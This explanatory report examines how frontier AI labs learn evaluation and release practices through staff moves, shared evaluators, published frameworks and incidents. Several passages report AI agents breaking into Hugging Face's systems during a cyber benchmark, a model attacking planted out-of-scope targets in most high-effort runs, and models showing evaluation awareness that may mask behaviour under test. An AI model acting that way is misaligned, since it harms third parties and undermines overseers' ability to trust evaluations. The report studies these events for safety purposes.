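# How frontier AI labs learn evaluation and release practices: peer exchange and learning from incidents

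## What evaluation and release practices are, and where lessons about them come from

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a lab offers a new model to the public, it runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do that inform a safety decision. The lab's release practice is the rules and steps it then follows to decide whether, when and to whom to release the model, and with what safeguards. Labs usually publish the main rules in a safety framework, a policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, and report each model's results in a document called a system card.

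Much of this testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to a November 2026 Business Standard article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Labs can improve their testing through peer exchange, which means learning from other labs through people who change jobs, published documents, private contacts and international forums. They can also learn from incidents, in which a model or a lab's safeguards failed and caused harm or an unauthorised effect, and from near misses, which could have become incidents but did no harm by chance or were stopped by a safeguard in time.

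### From training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published enough for an outsider to follow the whole process, which began long before the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes controls on OpenAI's own use of the model. The company encrypted the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job. It also introduced alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, and required each version to pass them before internal use. Work that did not meet the new conditions had to wait. It is hard to know when an unfinished model needs such controls. OpenAI tightened them when it judged that Astra might reach the top level of its framework, some weeks before it confirmed the finding.

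That level is "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Testers have to turn that definition into measurements. Among other tests, they used ExploitBench, a benchmark with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but the score was hard to interpret because in one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different one it recalled, which had become public in 2024. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the training data had contained material that gives away the answers, and built a replacement benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge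 cutoff.

The company's security experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser without hints, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Textbooks cover contamination, but someone has to go through the transcripts and the build to see that a particular perfect score deserves suspicion, or that the software on the test machine differs from the software people use.

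Deciding what counts as "hardened" also requires judgement. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results alone would not have settled the classification. But OpenAI classified the model as Critical, based on OpenAI's benchmarks and its experts' work on the browser and an operating system.

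Tests of behaviour, by contrast, measure what a model does when nobody has told it to cross a line. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later built a test based on that event. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second target in the surrounding test infrastructure, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, attacked the planted targets in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra attacked them in none.

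On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. One reason is that a model may behave better when it takes its situation for a test. Signs of this in a model's written reasoning are called evaluation awareness. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks, such signs appeared in 8.83% of Astra's runs and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. The people who build these evaluations therefore need a feel for what makes a situation convincing. According to Business Standard's summary of a November paper, Anthropic raised a related worry that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a real conversation develops.

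Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety work, are also involved before launch. Four private firms tried to jailbreak Astra, or get around its safeguards with specially designed prompts. OpenAI gave them an interface that showed at which stage a safeguard had blocked an attempt, which ordinary customers cannot see. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests the group thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but let through 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. For alignment, OpenAI turned to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator.

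A lab has to decide how much such testers may see, and its experience with particular testers matters to that decision. OpenAI explains that testers who return for several launches learn its policies and refine their attacks. OpenAI also reports these results in its own card, while some evaluators publish separately. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan tests models as they come out, posts the results and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

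Someone then has to decide whether the model's safeguards are good enough for release. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. For Astra, the group had an internal report with details that OpenAI withheld from the public, and the company's leadership made the final determination. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves much to judgment. Leaders judge what is sufficient by looking at earlier launches and how those turned out. In late September, OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

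A decision to release a model usually comes with conditions on access. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing small programs to prove that security flaws were exploitable, it completed 2.4% of tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a looser configuration for vetted defenders. A lab must therefore know whom to trust with which configuration, and how much obstruction legitimate users will tolerate. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

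After release, a monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. It runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes, and for some kinds of software request it can raise an alert but not pause anything automatically. Staff have to set its thresholds, and they can learn how many false alarms a setting produces only from real traffic. The tests also need attention after release. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

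Other labs take similar steps. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, includes sections on model evaluations, external testing and a risk assessment process. But Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that labs often test different things, and that two labs reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

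### What it means for an organisation to learn

Some of this knowledge is easy to write down, such as a threshold or a list of approved testers. Researchers who study organisations call this explicit knowledge. Other knowledge is tacit, such as the sense that a score looks too good. People acquire it by doing the work and have trouble writing it down, so a lab tends to lose it when they leave.

Organisational learning is more than the sum of what employees know. An organisation has learned when its routines change and the change outlasts the people who made it. Suppose an engineer notices that a model is recalling old vulnerabilities on a benchmark. If she resigns and the next team accepts the benchmark results without question, the lab has not learned what she did. The lab has learned it if every capability test now includes a check against recent flaws and the new team runs that check routinely.

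In the 1970s, the theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two kinds of organisational learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error without changing its rules or goals. Argyris compared this to a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room gets too cold. In double-loop learning, the organisation changes the rule or goal behind the action, which is like reconsidering what temperature the thermostat should be set to.

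OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of the single loop. OpenAI saw that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted the boundary at which it refuses high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card's account of this and comments that the adjustment only partly fixed the problem. The adjustment changed the model but not the standard OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a model.

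The best candidate for double-loop learning is the alignment test that OpenAI now runs before its own employees use a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists it among the steps the company took for Astra. Release decisions used to be mainly about the public, but a failed test can now stop a model before staff use it for their work, which changes what counts as a release. The example is only partly new, since the April 2025 version of the framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached Critical, and OpenAI was in part applying that rule for the first time. The test also followed both the Hugging Face incident and the finding that Astra might be Critical, and the public record does not show how much each influenced it.

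A lab needs both single-loop learning, which corrects errors under the existing rules, and double-loop learning, which changes the rules themselves. If it rewrote its release rules after every failed test, it would soon have no stable rules to apply.

### Four sources of lessons

A lab can learn from routine practice or from failure, and from its own experience or someone else's. Three of the cells below contain cases from 2026, and the lower-right cell contains a hypothetical case.

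| | From routine practice | From failure |
|---|---|---|
| **From the lab's own experience** | OpenAI doubts a perfect benchmark score and builds a test from newer flaws. | OpenAI builds a test of unauthorised attacks after its agents break into Hugging Face. |
| **From another's experience** | OpenAI limits early access to Astra, a step that resembles Anthropic's earlier release of Mythos. | A second lab studies the Hugging Face break-in and closes the same gap in its own test systems. |

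The comparison in the lower left comes from Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), which says that the phased release "echoes" Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities. This resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI learned from Anthropic, because two labs with similar models and worries could take the same precaution independently. Showing that one learned from the other would require a document or a witness.

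The lower right holds what researchers call vicarious learning, in which an organisation changes its own practice because of what happened to another. Here peer exchange and learning from incidents overlap, because the lab learning from the incident was not there, has none of the logs and cannot question the engineers who were on duty. It can learn only what reaches it through a published report, a conversation, a new employee or some other form of exchange. It may learn from a news story that agents escaped from a test, but it needs to know how they got out to find out whether its own systems have the same weakness.

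Some lessons spread through shared tools. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline and prevents the model from installing extra software during a run. Any lab that adopts this version gets these restrictions, even if its engineers don't know the reason for them.

### Five steps, and adoption on paper

Whatever its source, a lesson changes an organisation only after five steps: someone must notice it, explain it, pass it on, adopt it and retain it. In the Astra evaluations, for example, OpenAI noticed that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines, limited accuracy. The explanation was that the program could not reliably trace a flaw to the source code responsible. OpenAI had a second AI agent review each attempt and check whether repairing that code would defeat the attack,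 and passed this improvement on to the benchmark's maintainer. The maintainer, and then the other labs that use the benchmark, had to decide whether to adopt it. The lesson would be retained if later versions kept the better grading.

A lesson can stall at any of these points. OpenAI noticed a fault and corrected Astra's health scores, but its published notes mention only "a misconfiguration", so other labs can't tell what to check in their own set-ups. If an explanation is wrong, the later steps spread the mistake.

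Adoption needs the closest look because its two forms look alike from outside. A lab adopts a practice on paper when it takes over the wording without changing what it does. It adopts the practice in fact when staff act differently, even when the lab loses something by it. A framework may require a failed test to block a release while managers grant an exception whenever a deadline approaches, and a reader of the framework would not know. Evidence that a company accepted such a loss is more telling. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and kept some larger runs on hold for longer. That goes beyond a change of wording, although the account is the company's own and covers one occasion.

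Retention takes longer to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again has a section on internal deployment, so the company has kept reporting on that subject for at least one more release. Eleven weeks is too short to show that a routine can survive a change of staff. Physical and technical barriers may last better than habits. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed their training after a pause this autumn. Such a barrier works even if the team has never heard of the incident behind it, but the team may later remove it as a nuisance if nobody recorded why it was there.

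## Staff who change employers and evaluators who serve several labs

When experienced staff leave a lab, it loses much of their knowledge about its tests and why it runs them, and their next employer may gain that knowledge. Third-party evaluators also carry knowledge between companies, because they test models for several labs at once.

### What people know that documents leave out

Much of the tacit knowledge in evaluation concerns elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester gives the model tools, instructions and time, reads the transcripts to see where it got stuck, changes the set-up and tries again. If the tester gives up too early, the lab records a low score for a capable model, which looks the same as a low score for a model that can't do the task. A written method can specify the tools and the number of attempts, but it is much harder to write down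 how to tell whether a failure comes from a clumsy tool or a real limit of the model. People learn this by watching many models fail for both reasons.

Stopping a launch also takes experience, because someone has to know how early to raise a doubt, what evidence the leadership will accept and who has the power to delay. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review what AI developers could learn from disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argue that besides permitting people to raise concerns, an organisation must agree beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive, or its managers will argue the matter afresh each time. A new head of safety can describe how such an agreement worked at her last company, but her new employer would have to make its own.

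### How much knowledge moves with a new hire

Researchers have mostly studied learning by hiring through patents, which list their inventors and cite earlier inventions. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. If the same holds for AI evaluation, a safety specialist will influence testing most at a young lab or in a new team, and least where colleagues already have their own methods.

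One weakness of such studies is that a firm may hire an inventor because it is already moving into her field and would have used her ideas anyway. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, tried to address this by pairing each recruit's earlier patents with similar patents from the same field and year, and comparing how the hiring firm's citations to the two groups changed after the move. On average, citations to each of the recruits' patents rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 a year. After allowing for the change in citations to the comparison patents, they estimated an average increase of about 202%.

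But the recruit herself accounted for almost half of that increase, by building on her own earlier work. Inventors who had not collaborated with her accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected her share to shrink as colleagues absorbed what she knew, but it stayed high for years. Citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge, and Singh and Agrawal do not claim to have fully established cause and effect. Still, the result suggests that a lab that hires an expert evaluator may have her tests for as long as she stays without its other teams learning to build them.

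Studying heart surgeons helps show whether skill itself carries over from one workplace to another. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used records of every coronary bypass operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 procedures by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Huckman and Pisano could therefore compare the same surgeon at different hospitals at about the same time, without having to separate the effect of a move from the effects of age and experience.

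The study measured performance by deaths in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients were. For each surgeon and hospital, it divided the observed death rate by the rate expected for such patients and multiplied the result by the state average. It estimated how the risk of death varied with the number of operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, or 18.9% of the average predicted risk. The same increase in operations elsewhere was associated with a fall of 0.01 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

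*The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) offers two explanations. A surgeon who often works with the same nurses and anaesthetists gets to know them, and a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients can demand its best staff. When Huckman and Pisano added a measure of the surgeon's influence, the gap between the two kinds of experience became statistically weaker, so they could not fully separate the explanations. Similarly, a safety leader with a long record at one lab knows which engineers to ask and can get computing time for another round of tests, but at a new company she has to build up that knowledge and influence again. No one has measured this effect for AI evaluators, whose mistakes are much harder to count than deaths after surgery.

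### Safety staff who moved between labs

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) recounts. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had worked on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic later restricted the release of Mythos. The shared staff make it more plausible that the two release decisions have a common origin than their similarity alone would, though seven years and many other influences separate them.

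Anthropic's founders could not have brought a safety framework from OpenAI, because OpenAI had none when they left. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The founders also disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and people can leave an employer with a firm idea of what it did badly. Such lessons lead the new company to do things differently, so anyone looking for matching practices would miss them.

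Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he said safety had taken a back seat to product development at OpenAI. A year later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 was its first to include a broad assessment of a model's alignment. The timing is consistent with Leike having influenced this change, but Anthropic had alignment researchers before he arrived, and its models were by then doing longer tasks with less supervision, which gave it another reason to test their behaviour.

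Andrea Vallone made the same move early in 2026. At OpenAI she had founded the Model Policy team and led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her field is fairly distant from an alignment team's usual work, and based on the findings of Song and colleagues, that distance should make it easier for her to bring in something new. No public document yet connects a change in Anthropic's evaluations with her arrival.

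Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, which made him its head of preparedness in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro had spent about nine months at Anthropic. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for its Gemini models, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026).

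His case looks like the best candidate for a visible transfer of practices between labs, since OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra and limited the model's release within seven months of hiring him. He may well have mattered a great deal, but the public record does not allow anyone to separate his influence from other causes. He left Anthropic before it announced Mythos, so he can have seen at most the preparations for that release. OpenAI's rule on safeguards during development was older than his appointment, and the Hugging Face break-in would have pushed any head of preparedness towards stricter controls.

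Other staff have left labs for the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and built up the evaluator now called METR. It began as ARC Evals, a project of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. Christiano and several others went to government institutes. There is written evidence that ARC Evals influenced a lab. Anthropic's 2023 framework thanked it for help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities and credited it with originating the kind of policy that inspired Anthropic's own. Although Barnes came from OpenAI, her group mostly passed on its own later work rather than OpenAI's existing practices.

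Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Rai reports that Benton wants labs to disclose near misses and obtain independent assessments. METR gains someone who has worked on safety inside a lab, but it is too soon to see any change in its methods.

### What the figures on staff moves can show

Many staff move between labs, and Anthropic has gained the most from these moves. In 2025 the venture firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). Some people also return to their old employers. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes a group of staff at Thinking Machines Lab returning to OpenAI in January 2026.

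Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that in August 2026 used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3.

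Zeki's count of staff who changed employers does not show that they took evaluation or release practices with them. It covers all research and engineering specialities, and a person who built image models at DeepMind may never have run a dangerous-capability test. It also leaves out managers and executives, who are the most likely to have decided on a release.

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022 and OpenAI's by about 97%. At those rates, at least 60% of these staff at Anthropic, and about half at OpenAI, would have joined within the past year. A company growing this fast brings in a lot of outside experience but has few people who remember its earlier launches.

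Nolan also reports that the decline in DeepMind's hiring coincided with tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, a lab that tries to avoid publishing its methods may lose some of the people who know them, although competitors' pay and shares also drew staff away.

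### Google's written post-mortems

A company that wants to keep what its recruits know has to turn it into a routine. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, describe one way to do this in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. After a serious failure, they write a post-mortem that records what happened, its effects, the response, the causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. Teams agree beforehand on what makes a post-mortem necessary, such as data loss, a long outage or a fault that the monitoring missed. Otherwise an embarrassed team could decide that its failure was too small to write up.

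For the same book, Google interviewed engineers on its staff who had worked in fields where mistakes can kill people, including nuclear submarines, military aircraft, medical devices and lifeguarding, and compared their old practices with its own. The former lifeguard recalled that any rescue, however brief, led to a written report, and that after a serious incident the whole team reviewed what had gone right and wrong. The interviews do not show that any of these engineers introduced post-mortems to Google, and the book traces the blameless post-mortem to health care and aviation.

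"Blameless" means the writers look for weaknesses in the system and assume the people involved acted reasonably given what they knew. Engineers who fear punishment have reason to leave things out. Kroll and colleagues find the same approach in organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. They also warn against treating culture as something a company can install, because the same form can produce honest reports in one firm and empty ones in another.

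Google has senior engineers review drafts of its postmortems, circulates the finished versions widely and has new staff re-enact old outages for practice. An AI lab could do the same with evaluations it misjudged. If a benchmark was contaminated, for example, the postmortem would explain what first made the tester suspicious.

### Evaluators with several clients

A third-party evaluator can carry practices from one lab to another without its staff changing jobs. If its testers find that one lab's agent needs several more hours to finish a hard task, they can allow more time when they test the next lab's model. They can also bring their own tools, standards for judging severity and ways of spotting a contaminated test. METR and Apollo Research have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their staff have a range of experience that people inside either company lack.

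Contracts limit what evaluators may pass on. An evaluator usually may not tell one lab about another's unreleased model, the design of its safeguards or a weakness that the lab has not made public. It may not always be free to publish its own findings. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. A tester who has found a new way round one lab's safeguards will still know it when she starts on the next lab's model, and it may be unclear whether she can use it there. If she devised the method herself and names no client, she may be free to use it, but that depends on the wording of each contract. Her clients may benefit from the method without learning where it came from.

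Like the surgeons Huckman and Pisano studied, evaluators work in several organisations at once, so they fit the comparison better than staff who change jobs. If the comparison holds, an evaluator will do better work at a lab where it has tested often, whatever its experience elsewhere. That fits OpenAI's experience with returning testers, and it supports the longer presence that labs promised when they pledged to embed evaluators. But Huckman and Pisano also cite studies in which teams performed better as members got to know each other, then worse once they had been together for a long time. An evaluator that depends on a lab for repeat business may also hesitate to press an unwelcome finding.

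Labs that share an evaluator are also exposed to the same mistakes. Suppose that five labs each use a different tester, that each tester has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five use the same tester with the same method, and the flaw lies in the method, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of labs that miss the danger is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared tester no other lab's result would reveal the mistake. A faulty test environment can spread in the same way, and the 2026 test failures involving the contractor Irregular made this a practical concern.

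A lab can guard against an evaluator's errors by running its own version of the most important tests or by hiring a second evaluator that uses different tools. Both take time shortly before a launch, when labs have the least to spare. Evaluators can also help by publishing their methods, so that outsiders can find errors that every client has accepted.

### What the law allows people to take with them

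California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. Its Business and Professions Code allows only narrow exceptions, such as the sale of a business. An evaluator can therefore leave one lab and immediately join a competitor. Singh and Agrawal quote AnnaLee Saxenian's research on the region's electronics firms in the 1970s, which lost more than a third of their employees in an average year. Saxenian concluded that this turnover sped up the spread of technical know-how.

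British courts, by contrast, enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company held some British staff to non-competes for up to a year while still paying them. After a year away, a tester's knowledge of particular models is largely out of date, although her judgement about how to run a test should last longer. The British government has since consulted on reforms, including a ban on non-competes.

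Trade-secret law applies in both places. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Someone who leaves a lab may not take its unpublished test questions or safeguard settings, but may use the general skill gained there. Tacit knowledge is hard to sort into one category or the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that legal rights can only partly stop knowledge from spreading through job changes, because an item of information is so hard to define and to tell apart from similar ones.

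Neither country's law makes a general exception for safety, so an employee who knows of a dangerous flaw that also affects a competitor's models cannot simply tell the competitor. American federal law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, and California's 2025 statute on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who warn the authorities of catastrophic dangers. These rules help a warning reach the government, but they do not help it go directly to the engineer at another lab who could fix the problem.

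Non-disparagement agreements, in which people promise not to criticise a former employer, can stop them from sharing the most useful lessons, those about what went wrong. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It also removed the clause and released most former employees from it. Former employees released from the agreement must still keep company information confidential, so Jan Leike, who had also left OpenAI, could say publicly that safety had lost out to products but could not publish the internal results that might have shown how.

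### The cost to the lab that loses its safety staff

OpenAI has publicly lost more safety leaders than any other lab, and has often closed their teams afterwards. The Next Web lists the cases. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left. It closed the AGI Readiness team that October when Miles Brundage resigned, and the Mission Alignment team early in 2026. When it closed the Mission Alignment team, it moved seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Their individual knowledge stayed in the company, but they no longer worked together, and the surgery research suggests that a skilled person's performance depends partly on familiar colleagues.

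OpenAI lost more senior staff in the summer of 2026, when its heads of ethics and safety and its chief futurist all left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes that summer's personnel changes more to strategy than to the general movement of talent between companies. When departures drew similar attention in 2024, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing the safest AI systems and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

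OpenAI's work on Astra offers some support for that confidence. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left weeks before the launch. Gizmodo reported that Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over his teams, with Saachi Jain as interim head of safety systems. The company still completed the evaluations and classified the model as Critical. Either the routines could survive the loss of a leader or enough of the people who ran them had stayed. Neither would protect OpenAI if many of the testers also left, and people tend to follow colleagues they trust. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two researchers who had worked with him on the protein-structure system AlphaFold soon joined him, according to Nolan.

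Some of the turnover is deliberate. OpenAI moved its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor later left the team. The company also changes the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group every year, which it says balances continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. A new leader may question an exception that the previous one had come to accept. But she also needs a written account of why the group passed or held back earlier models, since the people who made those decisions may by then work for a competitor.

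## Copying what other labs publish

As soon as a lab publishes its safety framework, any competitor can copy a threshold, a committee or a whole procedure from it, without hiring anyone or paying an evaluator. Copying the words takes almost no effort, but the competitor has adopted the practice only if its staff also change what they do.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a trial framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to evaluate their models for severe risks, only these three already had detailed policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the deadline the Seoul signatories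 had agreed to.

An updated edition of the survey, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), checks the policies of twelve companies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to full elicitation, perhaps because it depends heavily on tacit skill.

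Six companies, including the three that published first, have all nine elements in their policies, while Cohere has four. These counts include every element that is present, however weak. For example, every policy has something on accountability, but that can be an annual outside audit or a sentence about governance.

### One threshold in three frameworks

Most of the frameworks contain a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each set two, and Google DeepMind sets one. The table compares the lower threshold from Anthropic and from OpenAI with Google DeepMind's. It uses the versions of the frameworks in force at the end of 2025, which METR reproduces.

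| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets the help** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| **Weapons covered** | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
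| **How much help** | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale in reference scenarios |
| **Compared with what** | The definition does not say | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

All three companies ask what a model adds to a non-expert's abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI describe that person in nearly the same words, and Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, use similar descriptions. It's impossible to tell from the wording who, if anyone, copied whom, since the companies may have taken the idea from the same advisers.

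The differences affect which models reach the threshold. If a model could help a science graduate build a radiological device, it would meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If a lab instead compares its model with whatever else is available today, the threshold becomes harder to reach each year because everyone's models improve.

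Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest for an outsider to apply, because it depends on scenarios and an estimate of expected harm. The previous version was more concrete and mentioned laboratory protocols and self-replicating agents. The company did not publish a reason for the change, though its staff may have found the older wording too narrow to be useful.

### How much a lab could gain by copying

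In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how strong the commitments are. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Six other companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework to score.

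The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, risk analysis how much risk it accepts and how it sets thresholds, risk treatment its safeguards, and governance who makes decisions and who checks them. A company could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earned more than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

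Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues then took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these scores with the same weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54%. A company that had copied the best available clause on every criterion would get this score.

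That company would have a management risk committee like G42's, an advisory group like OpenAI's and a senior officer responsible for the framework, like Anthropic's. It would also hold regular emergency drills, as NVIDIA promises to do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier, so the leading labs could learn from smaller ones too. These smaller companies may also find it easier to promise a lot, because they are less likely to build models that require them to act on those promises.

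The last column of the table below shows the share of a typical company's shortfall that copying could remove. It is the gap between the median and the peer ceiling, divided by the gap between the median and a full score.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Share of the shortfall that copying could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 37% |
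| Risk analysis | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| **All areas** | **18%** | **54%** | **44%** |

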